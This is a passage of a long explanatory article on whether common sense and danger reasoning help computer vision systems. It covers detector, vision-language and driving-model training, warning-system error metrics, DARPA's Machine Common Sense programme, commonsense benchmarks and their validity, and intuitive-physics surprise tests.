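# Common sense and danger reasoning in computer vision: what they mean, how they are tested and whether adding them helps

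## How vision models describe a scene and what they leave out

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. Current models can list most of the objects in a photograph and mark where each one is. Judging whether something in the photograph is about to hurt somebody is a different task, and when models fail at it, researchers often blame a lack of common sense, the everyday knowledge about objects, people and events that nearly all adults share.

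A car is moving down a residential street when a ball rolls into the road from between two parked cars. DrivingTests.co.nz, a practice site for learner drivers in New Zealand, has a multiple-choice question about almost exactly this scene. The correct answer is to slow down and be ready to stop, because a child might run after the ball. No child is in view, but the driver can infer that one may be nearby from knowing that children play with balls and pay little attention to traffic when chasing them. How much of this a computer infers depends on the kind of model and on what its developers trained it to do.

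### Detectors

A detector finds objects in an image and gives each a label, a confidence score and the coordinates of a rectangle, or box, around it. For the street scene, the labels and scores might be "car, 0.97", "car, 0.95" and "sports ball, 0.81" (invented figures). *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent detector that returns at most 300 detections per image, with six numbers for each, enough for four box coordinates, a confidence score and a label.

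Developers train a detector on images in which people have already drawn and labelled the boxes. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the model's output is, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the loss smaller. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020) the loss for an object has the form common to most detectors:

loss = −log p(correct label) + box error

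If the model gives "sports ball" a probability of 0.8, the first term is 0.22; at a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. The second term grows as the predicted box gets further from the drawn one. Neither term depends on what the ball is doing, so a mistake about a ball on a shop shelf adds as much to the loss as the same mistake about a ball in front of a moving car. The usual test score, mean average precision, does not depend on what objects are doing either. It is an average over object classes, so the frisbee class counts as much as the person class. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, YOLO26 scores between 40.9 and 57.5, depending on the size of the model.

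A detector cannot draw a box around a child who is still behind a parked car, and it may also miss the ball. Jocher and colleagues point out that in earlier YOLO training, the smallest objects could fall between the grid points where the model makes its predictions, and so contribute nothing to learning. YOLO26 includes a rule to prevent this, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists small and partly hidden objects as open problems. If a car drives on past the ball, it can therefore be hard to tell whether the system lacks knowledge about children or its detector missed the ball.

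### Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides it into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model produces the text, and a connecting mechanism lets the language model draw on the image vectors as it does so. The text comes out one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the image and on the tokens before it:

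p(answer | image) = p(t₁ | image) × p(t₂ | image, t₁) × p(t₃ | image, t₁, t₂) × …

Training raises this probability for the text that accompanies each image in the training data.

Models can therefore learn about danger from text. People have written a great deal about balls, children and cars, including practice questions for learner drivers, so a current VLM given the picture and the question "What should the driver do?" would very probably answer correctly. The ball is thus a good illustration of the problem but a poor test of a model. However, captions of ordinary street photographs seldom list hazards, so a model trained to write such captions will probably not mention a hazard unless asked.

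Training on text may also affect which visual details a model keeps. Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VIVAS* that VLMs tend to discard detail that the text does not require. For example, "a quiet street with parked cars" is a good caption even though it leaves out the ball. To test this idea, they pretrained comparable models with and without an extra goal of predicting the image's own content. The extra goal raised the score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs, from 43.0 to 46.5, a modest gain. Of two simpler versions of the goal, one lowered the scores and the other barely changed them. The results fit their explanation but do not rule out others.

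After this first phase, developers usually train a VLM further to make it a better assistant. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes three such stages: training on example instructions with good responses, imitation of a stronger model, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward signal strengthens the better ones. The stated aims are instruction-following, reasoning and agreement with human preferences. People may well prefer an answer that mentions the child, but whether the model learns this depends on whether the training data includes such cases.

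### Video prediction models

A video prediction model learns to predict hidden or future parts of a video, either as pixels or as internal features (the numbers the network uses to represent a clip). V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, predicts features. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how it is trained. Patches are removed from a clip, an encoder turns the rest into features, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the features of the missing patches. The loss is the absolute difference between these predictions and the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the complete clip. Training needs no labels, so the developers could use more than a million hours of internet video. Because the model predicts features, it doesn't have to predict the position of every leaf on a tree, but it still has to predict more regular things, such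 as the path of a moving object. A 2026 successor, V-JEPA 2.1, extends the training signal to the visible patches, according to *V-JEPA Policy* (2026), which uses the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder for robot control.

Such a model should predict a rolling ball well, but a child following the ball is harder to predict. Suppose that a child follows in one out of twenty clips in which a ball rolls into a road. A model that must make a single prediction minimizes its expected absolute error by predicting the median outcome, in which no child appears. A driver slows down because a child could be hurt in that one case, but the loss does not take that harm into account. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes the more general point that good prediction in feature space does not prove that the features preserve the distinctions that matter for reward.

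The priority for models that generate pixels is instead photorealistic video, according to *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). Such a model could generate a hundred continuations of the street scene, and a few might include a child, but another component would still have to identify those few as the ones that matter.

### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that outputs robot movements. *AdaVLA* (2026) describes the input as camera images, an instruction and the robot's current state, and the output as a short run of actions. Training is mostly imitation. The model learns to turn random noise, step by step, into the movement in a recording, with squared error as the loss. This takes many recordings. The largest source of robot demonstrations for *CogACT2* (2026) contains 946,507 episodes, or 2,376 hours.

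The same design can drive a car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo first writes a short text that links a driving decision to its causes, then produces a path for the vehicle. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the two training goals, matching a reference text and matching a reference action. If the driver in a recording slowed down for a ball, and the reference text gives a possible child as the reason, the model is trained on an example of danger reasoning. But it learns about the danger only indirectly, from the text and the driver's action, and only as often as such events appear in the recordings. NVIDIA's own *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) addresses this weakness, noting that driving systems trained by imitation remain brittle in rare, safety-critical situations, where examples are few. NVIDIA added reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning and keep the actions consistent with it.

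The basic training goals are to match labels and boxes, text, missing parts of a video, or recorded movements. None of these goals includes a term for harm. Each model can still learn something about danger from what people wrote or how they drove, and developers can add warnings, penalties or rewards afterwards.

### Counting the errors

A warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a safe scene judged dangerous, and a miss is a dangerous scene judged safe. The counts below are invented and describe a warning system's results on 1,000 street clips, 50 of them dangerous.

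| Invented counts | Dangerous clips | Safe clips |
|---|---|---|
| System gives an alarm | 40 | 95 (false alarms) |
| System gives no alarm | 10 (misses) | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Recall is the share of real hazards that the system catches, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Plain accuracy, the share of all clips judged correctly, is 89.5%. A system that never gives an alarm would score higher, at 95%, but catch no hazards. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of dangerous clips judged correctly (80%) with the share of safe clips judged correctly (90%). On this measure the warning system scores 85%, while one that never gives an alarm scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

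Precision also depends heavily on how common danger is. If the same system, with the same error rates, runs on 100,000 clips of which only 50 are dangerous, it still catches 40 but now gives 9,995 false alarms. Precision falls from 30% to 0.4%, while recall and balanced accuracy stay the same. Many tests contain a much larger share of dangerous scenes than a street does, so precision on a test can be a poor guide to precision on the road.

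False alarms can be dangerous. In The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, wrote that self-driving cars were prone to brake suddenly for things no human driver would stop for. The most common accident involving these cars was a human driver hitting one from behind.

### Rare cases and distribution shift

The loss that developers minimise is an average over training examples, so rare cases have little effect on it. If a ball with a child behind it appears in one clip out of 100,000, a model can fail on every such clip and its average loss will hardly change. Researchers call the many individually rare situations the "long tail". In principle, more data helps, because a larger dataset contains more examples of each rare situation.

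Distribution shift is a different problem, in which the inputs a system receives in use are unlike its training data. A detector trained on dry daytime streets may have to work in snow, or may encounter an unfamiliar object, such as a hoop or a pumpkin rolling into the road. A high confidence score offers limited protection, because the model learned to assign scores from its training data and can give a high score to a wrong answer on unfamiliar inputs. Developers can't simply collect the missing data, because they would first have to think of the cases it should cover.

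Mitchell argues for common sense, which she defines as broad knowledge about the world together with the ability to adapt that knowledge to new circumstances. For example, a person who has never seen a pumpkin roll into a road will still wonder who dropped it. Mitchell doubted that either more training data or explicit rules for unusual situations would give cars that ability.

### The claim

The abstract of a 2013 Microsoft Research talk, *Common Sense in Semantic Scene Understanding*, already described computers' lack of common sense as holding back research in computer vision. In its current form, the claim is that vision systems fail on hazards because they lack common sense and that adding it would make them more reliable.

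*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) builds on the argument that human drivers perceive objects and then reason about them, so a fully autonomous car must do the same. In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also use the example of the ball and the unseen child, and argue that the main obstacle for self-driving cars is moving from perception to reasoning. They add that perception is not solved and that weak reasoning can amplify its errors.

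The first half of the claim is hard to establish because several different faults can lead to the same collision. The detector may have missed the ball because it was only a few pixels wide. The model may have detected the ball but not associated balls with children. It may have learned that association and been able to state it when prompted, but the software never prompted it. Or the system may have expected a child to follow the ball but braked too late. In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, Adams considers anticipating the child the easy part and programming the car's response the tricky part. Extra knowledge about balls and children would supply the missing association, but it would not help the detector find a ball a few pixels wide or shorten the braking distance.

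## What machine common sense means and what question tests measure

To find out whether vision systems fail on hazards because they lack common sense, researchers need to define common sense and measure it separately from eyesight, memorised facts and general ability. They have worked on a definition since the 1950s without agreeing on one. They agree on easy examples, such as the fact that people have to be awake to eat, but disagree about whether common sense is mainly a way of reasoning, a large stock of facts, or something infants already have.

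### Three definitions

In 1959 John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a program that would solve problems by logical deduction from sentences that people gave it. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition* includes his definition, which says that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. Suppose a program stores the sentences "children run after balls" and "drivers should slow down where a child may run out". If someone adds "a ball has rolled into the road", the program should deduce, without being asked, that the driver ought to slow down. McCarthy's definition describes the program's reasoning but doesn't specify which facts it should start with.

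Other researchers started from the facts that make up common sense. Douglas Lenat led Cyc, a project to write common sense down by hand in logical form. He described common sense as what an encyclopedia assumes its readers already know, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. People seldom write such things down because readers would find them too obvious, which makes them harder for a model to learn from text.

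*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus, covers both knowledge and reasoning. It introduces the subject through questions that sound silly, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. It also discusses a photograph of the cook Julia Child's kitchen. A viewer infers that there is a table under the yellow tablecloth, that pegs or hooks hold up the scissors on the wall, and that the tap has a hot-water knob behind the dish rack, though none of these is visible. The paper's robot examples are closer to danger. If a cat runs in front of a cleaning robot, the robot should neither run it over nor put it away on a shelf. In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, Davis and Marcus later recall that the journal's cover showed a robot cutting a tree limb from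 the wrong side.

The third definition comes from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. In *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, Gunning (2018) used Wikipedia's definition of common sense as the basic ability to perceive, understand and judge things that nearly all people share and can reasonably be expected to have. He listed three kinds of background knowledge behind this ability: a general grasp of how objects behave (intuitive physics), a basic grasp of people's motives (intuitive psychology) and the facts that an average adult knows. Among other uses, he foresaw a service that would check whether another AI system's actions were reasonable and safe.

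Gunning proposed two strategies for building such a service. One system would learn from experience, as a child does, about objects, places and agents (people and other things that act on purpose). Researchers would test it against what infants can do between birth and 18 months. The other would learn by reading the Web, "like a research librarian", and have to answer questions about everyday facts in text and images.

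Correctly judging a picture of a pot whose handle sticks out over the edge of a stove takes knowledge from both strategies, and vision good enough to see which way the handle points. An infant's knowledge of objects, in Gunning's list of milestones, includes the expectation that things fall if nothing supports them under their centre of mass, but not the fact that boiling water scalds. A system that had read the Web could state that fact and advise people to turn pot handles inwards, but it might not notice the handle in the picture.

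### Default rules and their exceptions

Much of common sense consists of rules that usually hold. Davis and Marcus illustrate this with a taxonomy, a set of categories arranged by which contains which. A category passes its properties down to its members. If Lassie is a dog, dogs are mammals and mammals are furry, then Lassie is furry. Some properties are only typical of a category, so a narrower category can cancel them. Birds have the property of being able to fly. Robins inherit it and penguins do not. Such a default rule has this form:

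if x is a bird, and nothing known implies that x cannot fly, conclude that x can fly

A program using this rule concludes that Pip can fly if it is told only that Pip is a bird. If it is then told that Pip is a penguin, it withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary deduction, new facts can add conclusions but never remove them, because anything that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when new facts can remove conclusions, and McCarthy later developed a formal version of such reasoning.

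A default rule such as "birds can fly" lets a program act on the usual case until it has evidence of an unusual one. Writing the exceptions into the rule would be harder, because the list of penguins, ostriches, chicks, birds with broken wings, birds in small cages and so on has no obvious end. The program would also have to rule out every exception before it could conclude that a particular bird can fly.

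A driver who sees a ball in the road might assume by default that somebody is coming after it, but would drop that assumption after watching the ball fall out of the van in front. How easily a system should drop the default is partly a question of safety, since a system that drops it on weak evidence will miss children, and one that never drops it will brake for every ball. Some developers have written rules of this kind into their driving software.

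### Where common sense ends

The boundary between common sense and expert knowledge is unclear even in the datasets that researchers use for testing. In *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, Do, Li and colleagues (2024) contrast common sense with "referenced knowledge", which includes encyclopedic facts and expert knowledge. Of the many features they compared, the most useful for separating the two were whether people can acquire the knowledge through their own experience and whether it rests only on mutual belief. On this account, "mountains are high" is common sense, while the name of the US capital is referenced knowledge.

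The fact that water makes an oil fire worse is hard to classify. Many adults know it, so it could count as one of Gunning's facts that an average adult possesses. But most of them learned it from a warning and have never seen it happen, which puts it nearer to referenced knowledge. Much safety knowledge is like this. If common sense means what nearly all adults share, whether the oil-fire rule belongs to it depends on how many adults know it.

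A program can also appear to have common sense when it is relying on statistical regularities in its data. In June 2015 Davis and Marcus gave Google Translate the sentences "The electrician is working" and "The telephone is working". German uses different verbs for labouring and for functioning properly, and the program chose the right one each time because the German word for "electrician" often appeared near the verb for labouring in its data. When they put several words between the noun and the verb, the program used the verb for functioning properly with the electrician and the verb for labouring with the telephone.

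Current language models translate the longer sentences correctly, but they too learned from patterns in text, though far more complex ones, so a correct translation does not show whether they have anything like knowledge of electricians. Developmental psychologist David Moore and other members of DARPA's evaluation team suggest a practical criterion in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence* (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022). They acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on a definition of common sense, but they see general agreement that a system with common sense should carry an ability over to new situations with little or no retraining. By this criterion, tests should use situations absent from the training data, which is hard to arrange for a model trained on much of the internet.

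Perception isn't always easy to separate from common sense, though it may seem the easiest of the three because seeing a ball is different from expecting a child to follow it. In the kitchen photograph, according to Davis and Marcus, a viewer can identify the top of the chair on the far side of the table only because it matches the chair on the near side. Knowledge about kitchens and sets of chairs helps the viewer recognize the far chair, so a model that fails to label it might have poor vision, poor common sense or both.

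### DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme

DARPA funded a programme to pursue both of Gunning's strategies. For the infant strategy, some teams of engineers and psychologists built AI systems and other teams tested them. Moore and colleagues expected their test battery, PIAGET, to include about 40 tasks by the end of the programme in 2024. Their list of 22 concepts covers objects (for example, solid things do not occupy the same space), agents (they know only what they have seen or experienced) and places (landmarks help with navigation, and dangerous places should be avoided).

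The first eight tasks used short videos of possible and impossible events, and the systems had to signal which were implausible. One of these tasks tests whether a system expects a moving object to follow a continuous path. The evaluators varied four things:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Movement | straight across the room; nearer or further away while crossing; tossed in an arc |
| Event | possible; the object vanishes briefly on the way |
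| Screens | none; two screens that hide part of the path |
| Object | available for training; new |

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. The evaluators then made 50 sets of videos that differed in irrelevant details such as the colour of the walls. Because many of the combinations differ in only one factor, the pattern of errors helps to locate a fault. If a system does well with straight paths but badly with tossed objects, it probably has trouble following an arc, since both cases require the same knowledge that objects don't vanish. Few tests of AI systems allow this kind of diagnosis, which is needed to tell a detector that missed the ball from a system that detected the ball but didn't expect a child.

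Moore and colleagues report that on possible scenes, the systems did better on average when no screens hid the object. They also did better with straight paths than with tossed objects, and some systems handled new objects better than others did. Every system was biased towards calling scenes implausible, meaning it was more likely to reject a possible scene than to accept an impossible one. The evaluators had found the same bias in all their earlier tests of knowledge about objects. A similar bias in a warning system would produce false alarms, although an impossible event is not the same as a danger.

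The team was also moving towards tasks in which a system has to act. In one, a reward disappears behind one of two identical screens and the system must go to the correct side of the room. The reason for testing both ways comes from research on children. In studies that measure looking time, infants seem to notice when a falling object passes through a solid obstacle. Yet two-year-olds asked to reach for a falling object reach for where it would have landed without the obstacle. A vision system might likewise detect that something is wrong but fail to act on it.

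DARPA (2022) reported that researchers in its own programme had improved the performance of robots using only simulated training. Moore later gave a talk that he called a post-mortem of the programme, *What Developmental Science brings to the creation of Artificial General Intelligence*, whose topics included weaknesses of current AI that the programme had revealed. The summary of his interview on the podcast Human Centered, *Can AI Take Common Sense from a Baby?* (2025), describes one such weakness, that generative AI tools lack a baby's ability to generalise to new situations without further training. This is a broad judgement rather than a test result. The 2022 results came from systems that the programme's teams had built, so they can't show how well a current VLM would do.

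### Question tests on pictures

The second DARPA strategy relied on question tests, which were already common for text. In a classic item, which appears in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, a trophy would not fit in a suitcase because it was too big, and the question is what was too big. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The two versions form a minimal pair, two inputs that differ in one small detail and have opposite correct answers. A model that only associates trophies with bigness will get one of them wrong.

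A picture test adds an image to the question. Davis's web catalogue, *Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, lists more than twenty tests and datasets that use images. Three of them show how much the task can vary.

Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR) consists of about 290,000 multiple-choice questions on 110,000 movie scenes. In one well-known item, a waitress brings food to people at a diner table. One man is pointing at another, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes. The model must then choose the reason for that answer, which is that she is delivering food and might not know whose order is whose. With four options at each step, random guessing gets both right about 6% of the time.

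When Rowan Zellers and colleagues introduced VCR in 2019, their own model, R2C, chose the right answer to about 65% of the questions, against 91% for people. It got both the answer and the reason right on 44%, against 85% for people. The developers had tried to prevent guessing from the wording by using correct answers to other questions as the wrong options. Even so, the language model BERT chose the right answer about 54% of the time without any image, compared with 25% expected from guessing, which means that much of R2C's score did not require vision.

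WHOOPS! has 500 synthetic images that violate common sense, such as one of Albert Einstein holding a smartphone. In the most demanding of its four tasks, a model has to explain in its own words what is wrong with the picture. When WHOOPS! was released in 2023, GPT-3 and the vision-language model BLIP-2 did worse than people. The smartphone image is a questionable test of common sense, however, because it depends on recognising Einstein and knowing roughly when he lived. The scene is also safe, so a model could do well on items like this one without being able to tell what might hurt somebody.

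Visual Riddles contains 400 items in which the answer depends on a small clue. In a typical scene, a person is scratching an arm with a mosquito nearby, and the question is why. In 2024, people answered 82% of the riddles correctly, and the best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, answered 40%. These riddles are closer to hazard detection, where the important thing may also take up very little of the picture. But a model that answers wrongly may have missed the mosquito, or may have detected it and failed to connect it with the itching. Each riddle comes with a hint, and if a model succeeds only once the hint directs it to the insect, the problem was probably perception.

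R2C, BERT and GPT-3 are outdated by the standards of 2026, and Google has replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro several times. These launch scores show how far behind people models once were, but they are not evidence that a current model lacks common sense. A high score today would not settle whether a model has common sense unless the questions require it and the scores predict something beyond the test.

### Whether the questions need common sense

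Do and colleagues examined two text-only datasets, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. Three annotators, all postgraduates who had worked on common sense, judged what sort of knowledge a sample of questions required. They found that 27% of the sampled items in CommonsenseQA (margin of error about 9 percentage points) and 56% in CommonsenseQA 2.0 (about 10 points) needed referenced knowledge rather than common sense. For example, one item in CommonsenseQA 2.0 requires a model to judge whether it is true or false that electrons are smaller than mesons, which very few adults could do from everyday experience.

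The researchers found that four language models, including Gemini Pro and ChatGPT, were 4 to 7 points less accurate on the items that needed common sense than on those that didn't. The effect on a total score is smaller. If a model gets 80% of the referenced items and 74% of the commonsense items right (invented figures), and 56% of the items are referenced, its total is 77.4%, which overstates its common sense by about three points. The larger problem is that when a new model gains five points on such a test, the gain may come entirely from knowing more physics and biology.

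The percentages also depend on how the annotators separated common sense from other knowledge. The opposite approach, which Do and colleagues quote from Davis, is to treat the boundaries as too vague to be worth making precise and to study the use of world knowledge in general. Someone who took that view would not count the meson question as an error in the dataset, but could no longer describe the score as a measure of common sense in particular.

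### Whether the scores predict anything else

A test with many odd questions could still be useful if models that did well on it also did well on other tasks that call for common sense. Psychologists call this criterion validity. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked for this using 23 open-weight language models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. All the tests were text only.

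Gevers and Daelemans used four well-known commonsense benchmarks. WinoGrande has items like the trophy question, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday situation, Social IQA is about people's intentions and reactions, and Physical IQA is about the use of objects. They also included a revised version of each, meant to remove flaws. They had helped to make the revised WinoGrande, and other researchers had made the other three. They then ran the same models on eight further tasks.

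A model did not have to write anything. For each answer option, the researchers calculated the average log-probability that the model assigned to its tokens, and they counted the option with the highest average as the model's answer. Four of the further tasks use the same few labels over and over, and a model may favour some labels whatever the question is. For these tasks they subtracted the label's score when "N/A" stood in place of the question:

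score(label) = log p(label | question) − log p(label | N/A)

Suppose a model gives "joy" a probability of 0.30 after a story and 0.25 after "N/A", and gives "fear" 0.10 and 0.02 (invented figures). "Joy" scores 0.18 and "fear" scores 1.61, so the answer counts as "fear", although "joy" was more probable after the story.

Gevers and Daelemans first compared models' rankings on the commonsense benchmarks with their rankings on the eight tasks. Models that ranked high on the benchmarks also tended to rank high on two tasks, False Beliefs and TRIP, and less consistently on a third, about sarcasm. For some tasks the relationship was negative. On average, a model's position shifted by six places between a benchmark and a task. The top three models on a benchmark and the top three on a task typically had only about one model in common.

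A correlation may also arise because some models are better at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore removed the part of each ranking that they could predict from a model's size, its family and its scores on three benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and science. After that, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant. As they point out, with 23 models and so many factors to allow for, the analysis could easily miss a real relationship, so the result does not prove that the benchmarks measure only general ability.

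For their last analysis, they fitted a formula to five families of models and used it to predict the sixth family's results, with and without the commonsense scores.

| Task | What a model has to work out | Did commonsense scores improve the prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | what somebody wrongly believes | yes |
| TRIP | whether events in a story are physically plausible | yes |
| Presupposition | what a sentence takes for granted | yes, but less |
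| Implicature | what a speaker implies | on one of two measures |
| Indirect Requests | whether a remark is really a request | on one of two measures |
| TimeDial | which time expression fits a dialogue | yes, on the single measure used |
| CEI | what a speaker feels | no useful prediction |
| SARC7 | which type of sarcasm a remark is | no useful prediction |

For False Beliefs, the best formula that included commonsense scores explained 48% of the variation in accuracy between models. Without those scores, the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. For TRIP, adding the scores raised the share of variation explained from about 4% to 45%. These figures slightly overstate the benchmarks' value because they come from the best of several formulas, but they are large enough to suggest that the scores contain some information beyond general ability.

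TRIP is the task closest to reasoning about hazards, because a model must track what happens to objects as people act on them. It also resembles the benchmarks, which may be why they predicted performance on it. Benchmarks did not generally predict tasks from their own domain better than tasks from other domains. The revised benchmarks also did not predict better than the originals. For example, WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88, while the revised version's was 0.35.

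None of the eight tasks involves pictures or asks whether somebody is in danger, and several have fewer than 100 items. The models were also fairly small and are now dated. The study therefore can't show that picture tests such as VCR fail to predict hazard detection. Still, anyone choosing a model for a safety task by its commonsense score should first check that the score predicts performance on that task, because in text this connection held for some tasks and not for others.

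### How far people agree

All of these tests assume that there is a correct answer that sensible people agree on. *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (Whiting and Watts, 2024) examined that assumption with 2,046 people and 4,407 statements. Each person rated 50 statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, used the same ratings to compare people with 35 language models. They gave every statement a score with two parts. Consensus is 0 if people split evenly and 1 if they all answer alike, so if a share p agrees, consensus is |2p − 1|. Awareness is the share of people who correctly predict the majority's view. The score is the geometric mean of the two:

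commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Nineteen of 22 people agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", which gives a consensus of 0.73. Twenty-one of the 22 expected most others to agree, so awareness is 0.95 and the score is 0.83.

To see how stable the scores were, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and calculated the scores for each half. The correlation between the halves was only 0.60. If one half wrote a test of common sense, the other half would dispute a fair number of the items. Part of this disagreement is chance, because each statement had an average of 23 ratings, which leaves only 11 or 12 per half. A standard correction for the smaller samples, 2r/(1 + r), raises the correlation to 0.75.

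The language models matched people less well than the two halves matched each other, with a correlation of at most 0.43. When each model was scored as an individual participant, 25 of the 35 fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of participants. Some of the lost points are weak evidence of poor common sense. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the saying "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree with it. The disagreement lowered its score, although 9 of the 21 people who rated the saying also disagreed with it.

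Whiting and Watts also looked for groups of people who all agree on the same set of claims. *Commonsensicality*, from their laboratory CSSLab, explains the method. Most of the groups contained either few people or few claims, so they found no large body of beliefs that nearly everyone shares. This result depends on how accurately a model predicted missing answers, since nobody had rated all the statements. Race and political leaning made surprisingly little difference.

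Culture is harder to assess from this sample, because all the statements were in English and the participants came from a single online work platform. Davis's catalogue includes a test that does address culture, GD-VCR. Its 886 questions require knowledge of local customs and cover 328 images, mainly from films and television series made in East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the West.

The collection included many proverbs and opinions, but people agreed most on plainly worded factual statements about the physical world. Nguyen and colleagues found that factual statements scored about 9 points higher than opinions on a 100-point scale. Almost all the language models also did better on facts and on statements about the physical world. "Boiling water burns skin" is such a statement, so a test could reasonably treat it as having one correct answer, but "That pot is too close to the edge" is partly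 an opinion, and a dataset that gives it a single label may hide real disagreement among the people asked.

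## Physical plausibility and tests with impossible events

When people rated statements for common sense, they agreed most about plain facts of the physical world, so physical expectations suit a test that assumes one correct answer. Researchers can test these expectations without language by showing a model a video of an impossible event and measuring how far the video departs from the model's prediction. Early results looked very good, but several studies from 2026 cast doubt on what the measurement means.

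### What counts as plausible

An event is physically plausible if it could happen under ordinary physics. Tests of plausibility cover only a small part of physics, mostly what infants come to expect of solid objects. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *IntPhys 2*, use four principles:

- **Permanence:** an object continues to exist when it is out of sight.
- **Immutability:** an object keeps its shape and structure.
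- **Continuity:** an object moves along an unbroken path and does not jump from place to place.
- **Solidity:** an object takes up space, so another object cannot pass through it.

Other tests add gravity, support, inertia and collisions. The principles overlap. For example, if a ball rolls behind a screen that hides a wall and comes out on the far side, it has either passed through the wall or jumped past it.

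These principles also apply in traffic. A driver who sees a child walk behind a parked van uses object permanence to infer that the child is still there. Inferring from a rolling ball that a child may be nearby takes more than object permanence, because the driver has never seen the child.

### The violation-of-expectation test

Infants cannot say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees two matched events, one possible and one impossible. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out or never reappears. If infants look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that they did not expect it. Infants might also look longer because they prefer one scene, so researchers reduce this risk by first showing ordinary events until the infant is used to them.

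DARPA's infant test battery and IntPhys, a set of simulated videos first published in 2018, both adapt this method for AI systems. IntPhys and its successor, IntPhys 2, group their videos in fours. In one scene from IntPhys 2, a silver ball rolls down a path, which is blocked by a brick obstacle in two videos and clear in the other two. In each pair, the ball changes course in one video and rolls straight on in the other.

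| | Ball changes course | Ball rolls straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the path | possible | impossible |
| Clear path | impossible | possible |

Each motion appears in two settings and is possible in only one of them. A model that reacts only to changes of course, and ignores what is on the path, will judge one setting correctly and the other wrongly, so it will score 50%, the same as guessing.

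### The surprise score

For a video prediction model, prediction error takes the place of looking time. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a model a few frames and had it predict the features of the frames that followed. They then compared the prediction with the features that the model's encoder computed once it had the real frames:

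surprise at time t = ‖ predicted features − actual features ‖₁

The bars with the small 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. "Surprise" is only a name for this error. The researchers repeated the calculation starting from every second frame and took either the average or the maximum over the whole video.

For a matched pair of videos, Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the comparison as

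S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

where E is the mean prediction error for a video. A positive S counts as a correct answer. If the impossible video has an error of 0.574 and the possible one 0.566 (invented figures), S is 0.008 and the model gets the point. The subtraction removes whatever makes both videos hard to predict, such as a busy background.

A warning system in a kitchen has no matched video whose score it can subtract, so it would have to compare a single video's score with a fixed threshold, which is much harder. In the tests by Garrido and colleagues, the IntPhys videos that violated permanence had an average surprise of about 0.57, and their possible counterparts 0.56. The scores within each group varied by more than that difference, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016, so no threshold could separate the groups well. The maximum surprise worked better (0.61 against 0.58)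 because it uses only the most surprising moment and ignores the complexity of the rest of the scene.

Researchers usually test vision-language models by asking them which video is impossible. Some newer models allow another method. *PhiZero* (2026) describes a model that assigns each video a likelihood. The paper counts a pair as correct if the possible video gets the higher likelihood.

### Built-in physics and learned prediction

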